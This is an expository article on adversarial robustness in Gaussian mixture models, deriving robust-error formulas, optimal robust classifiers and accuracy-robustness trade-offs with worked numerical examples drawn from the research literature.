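# Adversarial robustness, accuracy and sample size in Gaussian mixture models

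## The data model, the adversary and the formula for robust error

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the standard illustration, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, an attacker changes each pixel by less than the eye can notice, and the classifier then labels it as something else, often with high confidence. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported this behaviour in deep networks and found that a perturbation made for one network could also fool a second network trained on different images. Defences have come slowly, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still count robustness to small, bounded perturbations as a largely unsolved "toy" problem.

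Adversarial robustness is hard to analyze partly because nobody can write down the distribution that photographs come from. Theorists have therefore studied Gaussian mixtures, where the distribution is known and the effect of an attacker can be written as a formula. The mixture here consists of two bell-shaped clouds of points, one for each class.

### The mixture and the adversary

Each example has a random label y, either +1 or −1, and an input x, a list of d numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean yμ and covariance matrix Σ. The vector μ is the centre of the positive class, −μ is the centre of the negative class, and Σ describes the spread of both. When Σ = σ²I, every coordinate has independent noise of standard deviation σ, and the mixture is isotropic. In statistics, the task of telling such classes apart is called discriminant analysis. *Adversarially Robust Generalization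 Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) brought this task into the study of adversarial examples, with isotropic noise and equally likely labels.

A linear classifier has a weight vector w, with one weight per coordinate, and predicts sign(w·x). The signed score y(w·x) is positive exactly when the prediction is correct.

Standard error is the probability that a classifier f mislabels a fresh, untouched input. For robust error an adversary moves first:

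robust error = P[ some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε gives f(x + δ) ≠ y ]

Accuracy is one minus error in both cases. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of the perturbation, as measured by the norm ‖·‖. An ℓ∞ adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε at once, while an ℓ2 adversary must keep the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation within ε. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (Cagnetta, Oliveira and colleagues, 2023) gives typical ℓ∞ budgets for image experiments as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 0.3 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The adversary may always leave the input unchanged, so robust error can never be lower than standard error.

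### Deriving the formula

Write the input as x = yμ + z, where z is Gaussian noise with covariance Σ. The signed score becomes

y(w·x) = w·μ + y(w·z)

The first term is a constant. The second is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), or ‖w‖_Σ for short. The classifier is right whenever the sum comes out positive, so

standard accuracy = Φ( w·μ / ‖w‖_Σ )

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

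When the adversary adds δ, the score changes by y(w·δ). Under an ℓ∞ limit, the most damaging perturbation moves every coordinate by ε in the direction that lowers the score, δ = −yε·sign(w). This lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Under an ℓ2 limit, the most damaging perturbation is parallel to w, δ = −yεw/‖w‖₂, and lowers the score by ε‖w‖₂. In general, the largest possible drop is ε‖w‖_dual, where the dual norm of w is the largest value of w·δ over all δ of norm one. The ℓ1 norm is dual to ℓ∞, and ℓ2 is dual to itself.

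This drop is the same for every x. The adversary slides the whole bell curve of scores to the left by a fixed amount and leaves its width alone, which gives

robust accuracy = Φ( (w·μ − ε‖w‖_dual) / ‖w‖_Σ )

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, state both formulas for any covariance and any ℓp budget with p ≥ 1. The formulas don't depend on the proportions of the two classes, because the classes mirror each other and the classifier has no offset. They also depend only on the direction of w, not its length.

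The worst-case attack shifts the score by ε‖w‖_dual / ‖w‖_Σ standard deviations. With isotropic noise and an ℓ2 adversary, this shift is ε/σ for every linear classifier. With an ℓ∞ adversary, it is (ε/σ)·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when w puts all its weight on one coordinate, to √d, when all the weights have the same magnitude. This ratio accounts for much of the difference between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ results.

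### A worked example, and why dimension matters

Suppose μ is 0.2 in each of d = 100 coordinates, the noise in each has standard deviation 1, and w gives every coordinate weight 1. Then w·μ = 20, ‖w‖_Σ = ‖w‖₂ = 10 and ‖w‖₁ = 100. Standard accuracy is Φ(20/10) = Φ(2), or 97.7%.

If both adversaries have a budget of ε = 0.1, a tenth of the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate, the ℓ2 adversary lowers the score by 1 and accuracy falls to Φ(1.9), or 97.1%. The ℓ∞ adversary lowers the score by 10 and accuracy falls to Φ(1), or 84.1%. At ε = 0.2, accuracy is 96.4% against the ℓ2 adversary and 50% against the ℓ∞ adversary. The comparison is a little unfair because the same ε allows the ℓ∞ adversary a larger perturbation. Moving 100 coordinates by 0.1 each gives a Euclidean length of 1, so an ℓ2 adversary with a budget of 1 would also reduce accuracy to 84.1%.

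In the next table, ε is 0.1 and the Euclidean distance between the two class means is fixed, but that distance is spread over more coordinates in each successive row. Standard accuracy is 97.7% in every row.

| Coordinates d | Mean per coordinate | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.4 | 97.1% | 93.3% |
| 100 | 0.2 | 97.1% | 84.1% |
| 400 | 0.1 | 97.1% | 50.0% |
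| 1,600 | 0.05 | 97.1% | 2.3% |

A classifier that ignores its input and always answers +1 would have a robust accuracy of 50%, far better than the classifier in the last row. Each coordinate holds almost no information about the label. The classifier succeeds by adding up weak evidence from all 1,600 coordinates, so an adversary's small changes to each coordinate add up too.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument for linear models. If there are n coordinates and the average weight has magnitude m, an ℓ∞ change of ε can move the score by εmn, which grows with n even though each coordinate still moves by at most ε. The noise in the score also grows, roughly like √n when the coordinates are independent, so the attacker's advantage grows like √n. It doesn't grow if the classifier relies on only a few coordinates. The textbook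 *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) calculates the change needed to reverse the score exactly, which is to move each coordinate by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁ against the sign of its weight. In high dimension the denominator is often huge.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tried it on real digits, training logistic regression, a linear classifier, to tell 3s from 7s. On pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ attack with ε = 0.25 raised its error from 1.6% to 99%. Changes of that size are plainly visible, but people can still read the digits easily.

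Random noise of the same size does very little, because its effects on different coordinates mostly cancel. In the 100-coordinate example, adding +0.1 or −0.1 at random to each coordinate shifts the score by about 1 in either direction, and accuracy stays at 97.7%. The adversary shifts the score by 10 in the harmful direction. Training on noisy inputs is therefore a weak defence. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a neural network on digits with random pixel noise, and it still misclassified 86% to 90% of attacked digits, about the same as a network trained without noise.

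A fixed ε therefore becomes overwhelming as d grows, so theorists who let d go to infinity have to shrink it. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi set ε to a constant multiple of the norm of μ, because an adversary who can move a point by 2μ can turn any example of one class into a typical example of the other, and the learner can then do no better than guess.

### Adversarial training

The standard defence is adversarial training, which replaces each training example by its worst allowed perturbation before computing the loss. With n examples and a loss function ℓ that falls as the signed score rises, the learner solves a min-max problem:

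minimise over w the average over i of max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ( yᵢ w·(xᵢ + δᵢ) )

For a deep network, nobody can solve the inner maximum exactly, so practitioners approximate it by taking repeated gradient steps on the input and pulling the input back whenever it leaves the allowed region. For a linear classifier, the derivation above shows that the worst perturbation subtracts ε‖w‖_dual from the score. The learner therefore minimises the average of ℓ( yᵢ w·xᵢ − ε‖w‖_dual ), which has no inner maximum to solve.

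With an ℓ∞ budget, this resembles penalising the ℓ1 norm of the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that the penalty here is inside the loss, so it can fade once the model classifies an example with a large margin, whereas an ordinary weight penalty always applies. The learner chooses the ε used in training, and it need not match the adversary's budget at test time.

### Why theorists use this model, and what it leaves out

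The model is convenient partly because closed formulas give the standard and robust accuracy of any linear classifier from three numbers, w·μ, ‖w‖_Σ and ‖w‖_dual. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi describe working out these numbers for a trained w as the bulk of their analysis. The optimal classifier is also known in important cases. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019) proved in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* that linear classifiers are optimal for Gaussian data even under attack, so considering only linear classifiers does not exclude a better one in that setting.

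Schmidt and colleagues prove lower bounds on sample size. They treat a learning algorithm as any function from n examples to a classifier, and show that every such function fails when n is too small. They regard the model's simplicity as a strength here, because a richer problem that contains the Gaussian one inherits its difficulty. This reasoning doesn't extend to positive results, since a defence that succeeds on two spherical Gaussians may well fail on photographs. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) proves lower bounds and gives an efficient estimator that matches them.

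Among other things, the model leaves out neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly around each input, and the success of their one-step attack supports this. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the proposal directly and found evidence against it. An image and its attacked version lay on different linear pieces of the network, with significantly more bends along the attack direction than along a random one. High dimension is enough to make a linear classifier fragile, but this evidence counts against the simplest form of the claim that real networks are fragile for the same reason.

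Some of what the Gaussian results count as robust error is unlike the failures that made adversarial examples famous. An attacked image of a panda still looks like a panda. In the worked example, however, w points along μ, so the classifier's boundary is already the best possible one for clean inputs, and any perturbation that carries a point across it moves the point to where the other class is more likely. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2025) calls an attack consistent when it fools the model while leaving the true rule's score unchanged. The paper studies a related set-up, in which a linear rule divides a single Gaussian cloud into two classes. When the labels are free of noise, the error from consistent attacks equals the ordinary robust error at a reduced budget, which goes to zero as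 the learned weights line up with the true ones.

An ℓp budget is only a proxy for whether two inputs look the same to a person. Rando and colleagues call robustness within an ℓp ball necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

### Three questions about one number

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why a trained classifier has high robust error: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, the data suffice but the computation is intractable, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. For the Gaussian mixture, it is convenient to combine the last two, which leaves three questions.

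- What is the lowest robust error possible for someone who knows μ and Σ exactly? This depends on the distribution and the adversary alone.
- How close can the best learner come to it from n examples?
- Where does a particular method, such as adversarial training with a given loss and budget, actually end up?

Other researchers make similar distinctions. Vilucchio and colleagues separate a statistical gap, which remains even with the best estimator at a given sample size, from an algorithmic gap, which better tuning can close. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies a simplified version of the architecture behind language models on the same kind of data. Kumano asks first whether the network can represent the optimal robust rule, then whether minimising the training loss finds it, and finally whether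 gradient-based training reaches it.

The 100-coordinate example shows why the questions need separate answers. Against the ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1, no classifier can exceed a robust accuracy of 84.1%, because the adversary can shift both class means to within 0.1 of zero in every coordinate. Suppose a learner doesn't know μ and estimates it by averaging yᵢxᵢ over 100 examples. By the formula, the resulting w typically has a robust accuracy of about 81%. Roughly 16 of the 19 percentage points of error come from the distribution, and no learner could remove them. The other three could mean that 100 examples are too few, or that plain averaging is a poor way to use them. One run of one method is not enough to determine which; that requires either a better method or a proof that covers every method.

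## The best robust classifier when the distribution is known

In the 100-coordinate example, the ℓ∞ adversary limited every classifier by moving the two class means towards zero. More generally, when the classes are equally likely and share a covariance matrix, the adversary's best attack is to move the means towards each other, and the best defence is the ordinary Bayes classifier for the resulting mixture. This robust Bayes classifier has the lowest robust error achievable when μ and Σ are known, just as the Bayes classifier for the original mixture has the lowest standard error.

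### Points that the adversary can make identical

Suppose a positive example and a negative example lie within 2ε of each other. The adversary can move both to the point halfway between them, where a classifier has to give a single answer, so it gets at most one of the two right. Bhagoji and colleagues built an exact formula on this observation, and it doesn't require Gaussian data. Pair off the probability mass of the positive class with that of the negative class, in whatever way leaves the smallest share C of the mass in pairs more than 2ε apart. For equally likely classes,

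lowest robust error = (1 − C)/2

If every positive point can be paired with its own negative point within 2ε, C is 0 and no classifier can do better than random guessing under attack. If every positive point is more than 2ε from every negative point, C is 1 and some classifier makes no errors, even under attack.

Finding the best pairing is an optimal transport problem, which asks how to move one distribution onto another with the smallest total penalty. Here the penalty is 0 for a move of up to 2ε and 1 for any longer move. Pydi and Jog (2019) gave a simpler proof of the same formula in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*.

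The formula also works on a finite set of points. Bhagoji and colleagues applied it to 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Against an ℓ2 adversary, adversarially trained networks made more errors than the formula's minimum, and the excess grew with the budget. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the two classes were so far apart that the bound gave little information. A low bound is only weak evidence that a good robust classifier exists, because 4,000 images are sparse in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and new images could fall between them.

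### Shifting the means

Gaussian classes don't require a search over pairings. An adversary can subtract one fixed vector z, with ‖z‖ ≤ ε, from every positive example and add it to every negative example. The classifier then faces another Gaussian mixture, with means ±(μ − z) and the same Σ. Any classifier's robust error on the original mixture is therefore at least its standard error on the shifted one.

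That standard error can't be lower than the Bayes error of the shifted mixture, which is Φ(−‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹). Here ‖v‖_Σ⁻¹ stands for √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), the length of v in units of the noise along it. The most damaging shift therefore solves

minimise ‖μ − z‖_Σ⁻¹ subject to ‖z‖ ≤ ε

This is a convex program, which standard software solves quickly. If z* is the solution, every classifier, linear or not, has a robust error of at least Φ(−‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹).

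A less lazy adversary could tailor the perturbation to each input, and it isn't obvious that this gains nothing. To see why it doesn't, take the Bayes classifier of the shifted mixture, which has weights

w = Σ⁻¹(μ − z*)

If some allowed z had a larger product w·z than z* does, moving z* slightly towards it would bring the means closer together, and z* would not be the solution. So w·z* is the largest value that w·z can take, which is ε‖w‖_dual. Putting this into the formula for robust accuracy gives

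(w·μ − ε‖w‖_dual) / ‖w‖_Σ = w·(μ − z*) / ‖w‖_Σ = ‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹

The robust error of w equals the lower bound. Bhagoji and colleagues first proved the result by translating both classes and then pairing them where they overlap. The convex program in this form and the proof by shifting come from *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*.

The adversary needs to know only the label of each example to do the greatest possible damage to the best classifier.

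*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proved that adversarial training with any strictly decreasing loss leads to this same optimal w, if the learner has unlimited data, uses a linear classifier without an offset and trains with the adversary's true budget. For weights of a fixed Euclidean length and isotropic noise, the attacked score is normally distributed with a fixed variance, so raising its mean lowers the expected value of every such loss. When adversarial training on such data produces a different classifier, the cause must be a finite sample, a different training budget or an optimizer that stopped early.

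### The adversarial signal-to-noise ratio

Statisticians measure the difficulty of ordinary two-class problems by the distance between the means in units of noise, 2‖μ‖_Σ⁻¹. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees* defines the adversarial signal-to-noise ratio as the distance that remains after the adversary's best shift, 2‖μ − z*‖_Σ⁻¹. The lowest robust error is Φ of minus half this ratio. The ratio also governs how fast a learner can approach this error with more examples.

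Two problems can have the same ordinary ratio but very different adversarial ratios. In an example from *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, the noise is isotropic with standard deviation 1 and the ℓ∞ budget is ε = 6/√d. One mixture has μ = (6/√d)(1, 1, …, 1) and the other has μ = (6, 0, …, 0). Both means have length 6, so without an adversary the best classifier for either mixture misclassifies about one in a billion inputs.

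Each entry of the spread-out mean equals the adversary's budget, so the adversary can cancel this mean completely, and the best robust error is 1/2. The concentrated mean loses only 6/√d from its one large entry. With d = 100, that leaves 5.4, and the best robust error is about 3 in 100 million.

### Shortening and soft-thresholding

With isotropic noise, the adversary's best shift is the allowed vector closest to μ in Euclidean distance. For an ℓ2 adversary, this is z* = εμ/‖μ‖₂, which shortens the mean by ε without changing its direction. The robust and standard classifiers are therefore identical, and the lowest robust error is Φ(−(‖μ‖₂ − ε)/σ) when ε < ‖μ‖₂.

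An ℓ∞ adversary can attack every coordinate separately. It shrinks each entry of μ toward zero by ε and sets entries smaller than ε in absolute value to zero, an operation called soft-thresholding. The robust classifier ignores the coordinates that the adversary can cancel. It also gives relatively less weight to the smaller remaining entries, because subtracting ε reduces them by a larger proportion.

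For example, with two coordinates, unit noise and μ = (2, 1), the standard classifier uses w = (2, 1) and has a standard error of 1.3%. The next table compares it with the robust classifier for three ℓ∞ budgets.

| ε | Robust weights | Standard error of robust classifier | Robust error of robust classifier | Robust error of standard classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.3% | 5.7% | 5.9% |
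| 1.0 | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 15.9% | 18.6% |
| 1.5 | (0.5, 0) | 2.3% | 30.9% | 41.2% |

When ε ≥ 1, the second coordinate is a non-robust feature because it helps on clean inputs but not under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues attribute such features to a mismatch between the norm that limits the adversary and the shape of the noise. If the adversary's allowed region has the same shape as the noise (a sphere for isotropic noise, a matching ellipsoid otherwise), every direction loses the same amount relative to its noise, and the same classifier is optimal at every budget.

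### Noise that differs between directions

An ℓ2 adversary also changes the best classifier when some directions are noisier than others. The largest product w·z under an ℓ2 limit comes from a z parallel to w, so z* = εw/‖w‖₂. Substituting this into Σw = μ − z* and writing τ for ε/‖w‖₂ gives

w = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ solves τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ = ε

Kumano, who uses this formula to show that trained transformers can attain the robust optimum, points out that it solves a regularized problem in which τ sets the strength of an ℓ2 penalty. If the coordinates have independent noise with variances λᵢ, the weights are μᵢ/(λᵢ + τ). At ε = 0 this is the standard rule, which gives a coordinate with little noise a large weight even if its mean is small. As ε grows, τ grows too, so the differences in noise matter less and the direction of the weight vector approaches that of μ.

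For example, let μ = (1, 0.2), with a noise standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 0.1 in the second. The second coordinate has the smaller mean but is more informative, because its mean is two standard deviations from zero and the first coordinate's is only one. The standard classifier weights the second coordinate 20 times as heavily as the first and has a standard error of 1.3%. An ℓ2 adversary with ε = 0.2 raises that classifier's error to 32.8%. The best robust classifier has τ ≈ 0.094 and weights the second coordinate only about twice as heavily as the first. This lowers the robust error to 17.5% but raises the standard error to 8.2%.

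The conflict disappears when μ is an eigenvector of Σ, meaning that multiplying μ by Σ changes its length but not its direction. The formula then gives the same direction for every τ.

### When one class is rarer

When the classes are imbalanced, the best robust classifier differs from the Bayes classifier, even with isotropic noise and an ℓ2 adversary. Let π be the share of the positive class, let the noise have standard deviation 1, and let t be an input's position along μ, measured from the midpoint between the means. The log-likelihood ratio in favor of the positive class is 2‖μ‖₂t, and the Bayes classifier answers +1 when this exceeds q = ln((1 − π)/π), the log-odds against the positive class. The adversary effectively shortens the mean by ε, which reduces the ratio at the same position to 2(‖μ‖₂ − ε)t. The threshold on t therefore moves further from the midpoint, from q/(2‖μ‖₂) to q/(2(‖μ‖₂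 − ε)).

In the example that Dobriban and colleagues plot, the mean has length 1, the positive class makes up 20% of the data, and ε is 0.5.

| Rule | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.69 (best on clean inputs) | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Threshold 1.39 (best under attack) | 13.7% | 18.6% |
| Always answer −1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |

Under attack, the best clean classifier does slightly worse than a rule that ignores the input. The robust classifier does better than both, but on clean inputs it mislabels 65% of minority-class examples, compared with 38% for the best clean classifier.

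Dobriban and colleagues also prove that for any classifier, some threshold along μ does at least as well on both standard and robust error. The thresholds between 0.69 and 1.39 therefore give the best trade-offs between the two errors that any classifier can achieve.

Their proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when expanded by ε in every direction. A classifier's robust error for one class is the probability of that class's error region after this expansion. They therefore replace each class's error region with a half-space of equal probability whose boundary is perpendicular to μ. This leaves the standard errors unchanged and cannot increase the robust errors.

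The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about the most powerful statistical tests, implies that the two half-spaces meet or overlap, so there is no unlabeled strip between them. Trimming any overlap leaves an ordinary linear classifier with errors no higher than before.

*The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban, 2021) uses the proof by shifting for any class proportions and any shared covariance under an ℓ∞ limit. The weights are still Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), and only the offset depends on the proportions. This version gives the robust optimum in more settings than the isoperimetric proof, but the isoperimetric proof also describes the trade-offs between the two errors.

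The Bayes classifier is least accurate on clean inputs when the classes are evenly split, because a lopsided split makes guessing easier. The robust classifier, however, can be more accurate on clean inputs with an even split than with a mild imbalance. When the coordinates have independent noise and the entries of μ are all the same size, this happens once ε exceeds half that size. The next table shows this effect for a single coordinate with μ = 1, unit noise and ε = 0.75.

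| Minority share | Standard error, Bayes classifier | Standard error, robust classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 40% | 15.4% | 19.1% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 22.9% |
| 20% | 11.2% | 19.2% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 10.0% |

When the minority class makes up 30% of examples, the robust threshold is 1.69, well beyond the minority mean, and the classifier mislabels three quarters of clean minority examples. At 10%, it mislabels nearly all of them, but this adds less to the overall error because there are fewer of them.

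### When the classes have different spreads, or there are three of them

The results so far assume that both classes have the same covariance. If one class is wider than the other, even the standard classifier needs more than one boundary. Pydi and Jog derived optimal robust classifiers for one-dimensional normal classes with different variances and found that the boundaries can depend on the budget.

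A simple example shows how far the decision boundaries can move. Let both classes have mean zero, with standard deviations 1 and 2, and consider classifiers that predict the narrow class inside an interval around zero. Without an adversary, the best interval is ±1.36. With ε = 0.5, setting the derivative of the robust error to zero gives ±2.35. The boundary moves because the adversary pushes narrow-class points outwards and wide-class points inwards, so the narrow-class density ε inside the boundary must now equal the wide-class density ε outside it.

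Adding a third class introduces a discontinuity in the best classifier. Dobriban and colleagues place three classes on a line and assign the interval between two thresholds to the middle class. If this interval is narrower than 2ε, the adversary can push every point out of it, so the classifier gets no middle-class example right under attack. Such an interval lowers accuracy on the outer classes without raising it on the middle class, so the best classifier either never predicts the middle class or gives it an interval wider than 2ε.

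Suppose the means are −1, 0 and 1, the noise standard deviation is 1, the outer classes are equally common and ε is 0.4. Under their formulas, the best robust classifier never predicts the middle class when that class's share is below about 42%. Just above that share, the best thresholds jump from zero to about ±2.34, and the classifier assigns almost everything to the middle class. Without an adversary, the strip assigned to the middle class widens gradually from zero once the share passes about 23%.

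Dobriban and colleagues prove that these thresholds are optimal within a broad family of classifiers, and among all classifiers when the middle class is rare enough. They conjecture that the thresholds are optimal among all classifiers in the remaining cases. The proof by shifting fails in general because the adversary wants to push middle-class points in both directions, and a single shift of the middle mean can't reproduce that. With three equally common classes at the same positions and ε = 0.3, the best pair of thresholds has a robust error of about 56%, but shifting the means gives a lower bound of at most 49%.

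### When the two optima agree, and what it costs when they don't

For balanced classes with a shared covariance, the standard weights are Σ⁻¹μ and the robust weights are Σ⁻¹(μ − z*), where z* is the adversary's best shift. Unless the adversary's budget is large enough to make the two class means coincide, the weights point in the same direction exactly when z* is parallel to μ. The following table lists the cases.

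| Mixture and adversary | Is one classifier optimal for both errors? |
|---|---|
| Balanced, isotropic, ℓ2 | Yes |
| Balanced, shared Σ, adversary's region shaped like the noise | Yes |
| Balanced, shared Σ, ℓ2 | Only if μ is an eigenvector of Σ |
| Balanced, independent noise in each coordinate, ℓ∞ | Only if all nonzero entries of μ have the same size |
| One class rarer than the other | No, even if isotropic with an ℓ2 adversary |
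| Classes with different variances | Not in general |
| Three classes on a line | Not in general |

Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues proved the ℓ∞ condition and a version for correlated noise. They call the symmetry it requires unimaginable in practice. If they are right, accuracy and robustness normally conflict to some degree under an ℓ∞ adversary.

For balanced classes and a small adversarial budget ε, the robust classifier's standard error exceeds the Bayes classifier's by at most a constant times ε². The Bayes classifier minimizes standard error, so a small turn of its weights has only a second-order effect, and the adversary turns them by an amount proportional to ε. The bound also shrinks exponentially as the classes move apart. The authors conclude that robust classifiers with nearly perfect accuracy are possible in principle when ε is small, but that practical algorithms rarely come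 close.

How small ε must be depends on the distribution. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues require, among other things, that ε be at most ‖μ‖²_Σ⁻¹ / (2‖Σ⁻¹μ‖₁), and the constant in front of ε² grows when the entries of μ are uneven relative to their noise. In the example with μ = (1, 0.2) and noise of 1 and 0.1, the limit is about 0.12. The best robust classifier against an ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 0.1 has a standard error of 1.6%, up from 1.3% at ε = 0. At ε = 0.2, the adversary can cancel the signal in the low-noise coordinate, so the robust classifier ignores that coordinate and its standard error is 15.9%.

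## How many weak features create a conflict with accuracy

Robustness reduced accuracy in the last example because the adversary could cancel a coordinate that helped on clean inputs. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) built an extreme version of this, a model in which almost all of the information about the label is in features that a small perturbation can reverse.

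The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is of order 1/√d. The model is therefore an isotropic Gaussian mixture plus one non-Gaussian coordinate.

With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. The scaled sum of all d weak features, T = (x₂ + … + x_{d+1})/√d, is Gaussian with mean yη√d and standard deviation 1. The classifier sign(T) therefore has a standard accuracy of Φ(η√d), which exceeds 99% when η ≥ 3/√d.

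An ℓ∞ adversary with ε = 2η can subtract 2ηy from every weak feature, which moves each mean from ηy to −ηy. This lowers the accuracy of sign(T) from 99.9% to 0.1%. In this example ε is 0.06, which is far too small to change the sign of x₁.

### The trade-off theorem

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can avoid this failure. If p < 1 and ε ≥ 2η, any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). The theorem covers nonlinear classifiers and classifiers designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

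The proof uses an adversary that leaves x₁ unchanged and reverses the weak features. If an example has label +1 and a correct x₁, then after the attack x₁ is still +1 and the weak features have the distribution of the negative class. A clean example with label −1 and an incorrect x₁ has the same distribution, so the classifier is right on the attacked example exactly as often as it is wrong on the clean one.

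Let A be the classifier's error rate on clean examples where x₁ is correct, and B its error rate on clean examples where x₁ is incorrect. Then

standard error = pA + (1 − p)B

robust accuracy ≤ pB + (1 − p)A

Multiplying the first line by p/(1 − p) gives pB + p²A/(1 − p). Because p ≥ 1/2, this is at least as large as the second line, which proves the theorem.

With p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19. A standard accuracy of 99% therefore allows a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and 96% allows at most 76%. To do better than 95% on clean inputs, a classifier has to predict against x₁ in some of the cases where x₁ is wrong. The attack makes the cases where x₁ is right, which are 19 times as common, look like the cases where it is wrong.

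The bound is tight at δ = 1 − p, where a classifier that uses only x₁ has accuracy p with or without an attack. No classifier can have higher robust accuracy, since robust accuracy also can't exceed standard accuracy.

The Bayes classifier for clean inputs combines x₁ with T. In the 10,000-feature example, its standard accuracy is 99.95%, and its error on clean inputs is less than half that of sign(T). The attack reduces its accuracy to about 0.6%, close to the theorem's limit of 1.0%. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) criticizes the model for suggesting that non-robust features alone give optimal accuracy, and offers a variant in which a classifier gains from using both robust and non-robust features. Even in the original model, the best classifier uses both, though the gain is small.

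### What standard and adversarial training find

Tsipras and colleagues' second theorem concerns soft-margin support vector machines, linear classifiers that minimize the average of max(0, 1 − y w·x) plus an ℓ2 penalty on the weights. The theorem assumes that η ≥ 4/√d, that p ≤ 0.975 and that the penalty is tuned so that w has length 1. Standard training gives a classifier with over 99% standard accuracy but under 1% robust accuracy against a perturbation budget of ε = 2η. Adversarial training, with any budget from 2η up to 1, gives a classifier whose standard and robust accuracy are both p.

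Standard training gives the weak features equal weights by symmetry, so the score is w₁x₁ + vT. When η = 4/√d, a classifier that uses T alone has an average loss below 0.0004. If v were less than 1/√2, the examples with an incorrect x₁ alone would add more than 0.016(1 − p) to the average loss, and this is at least 0.0004 when p ≤ 0.975. The trained classifier must therefore have v ≥ 1/√2, so T, which is usually near 4y, outweighs x₁. The attack moves T to around −4y, where it still outweighs x₁ but pushes the score toward the wrong label.

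Adversarial training sets the weights on the weak features to zero because ε exceeds η. The same soft-thresholding produced the robust Bayes classifier for isotropic noise. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for neural networks, in which features that an adversary can flip raise the training loss until training removes them.

Both halves of the theorem assume that the learner minimizes the loss over the true distribution, so neither result comes from a shortage of data. The distribution limits robust accuracy to p, and the training objective determines whether the classifier reaches that limit.

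### Changing the assumptions

Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed from the start that no classifier is both robust and very accurate. This assumption requires p < 1, because at p = 1 the classifier sign(x₁) makes no errors, even under attack, and the theorem places no limit on robust accuracy. The conflict is weak when p is just below 1. At p = 0.99, a classifier can have 99% accuracy both with and without an attack, so the conflict affects only the last percentage point.

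Restricting which features the adversary can change has a similar effect. *Rearchitecting Classification Frameworks For Increased Robustness* (2019) studies the same model under this restriction and replaces p in the bound with a larger p′. In the 10,000-feature example, a classifier that combines x₁ with four ninths of the weak features has 99.2% accuracy on clean inputs. If the adversary couldn't change those features, the classifier's robust accuracy would also be 99.2%.

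The condition ε ≥ 2η is just as important. When ε = η, the adversary can move the weak means to zero and erase their information, so robust accuracy still can't exceed p. But it can no longer make one class look like the other. A classifier can exploit this by following the sign of T when |T| > 1.5 and the sign of x₁ otherwise. With η = 3/√d, |T| is usually large on clean inputs, and the attack can only bring it close to zero.

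| Setting, with p = 0.95 | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2η, η = 3/√d, any classifier this accurate | 99.7% | At most about 6% |
| ε = η, η = 3/√d, cutoff at 1.5 | 99.7% | 89.0% |
| ε = η, η = 6/√d, cutoff at 3 | 99.99% | 94.9% |

In the last row, robust accuracy is almost at its ceiling and standard accuracy is almost perfect. For any fixed ratio ε/η below 2, a suitable cutoff approaches this result as η√d grows. The severe version of the trade-off therefore requires an adversary strong enough to make the weak features look like those of the other class, not just erase them.

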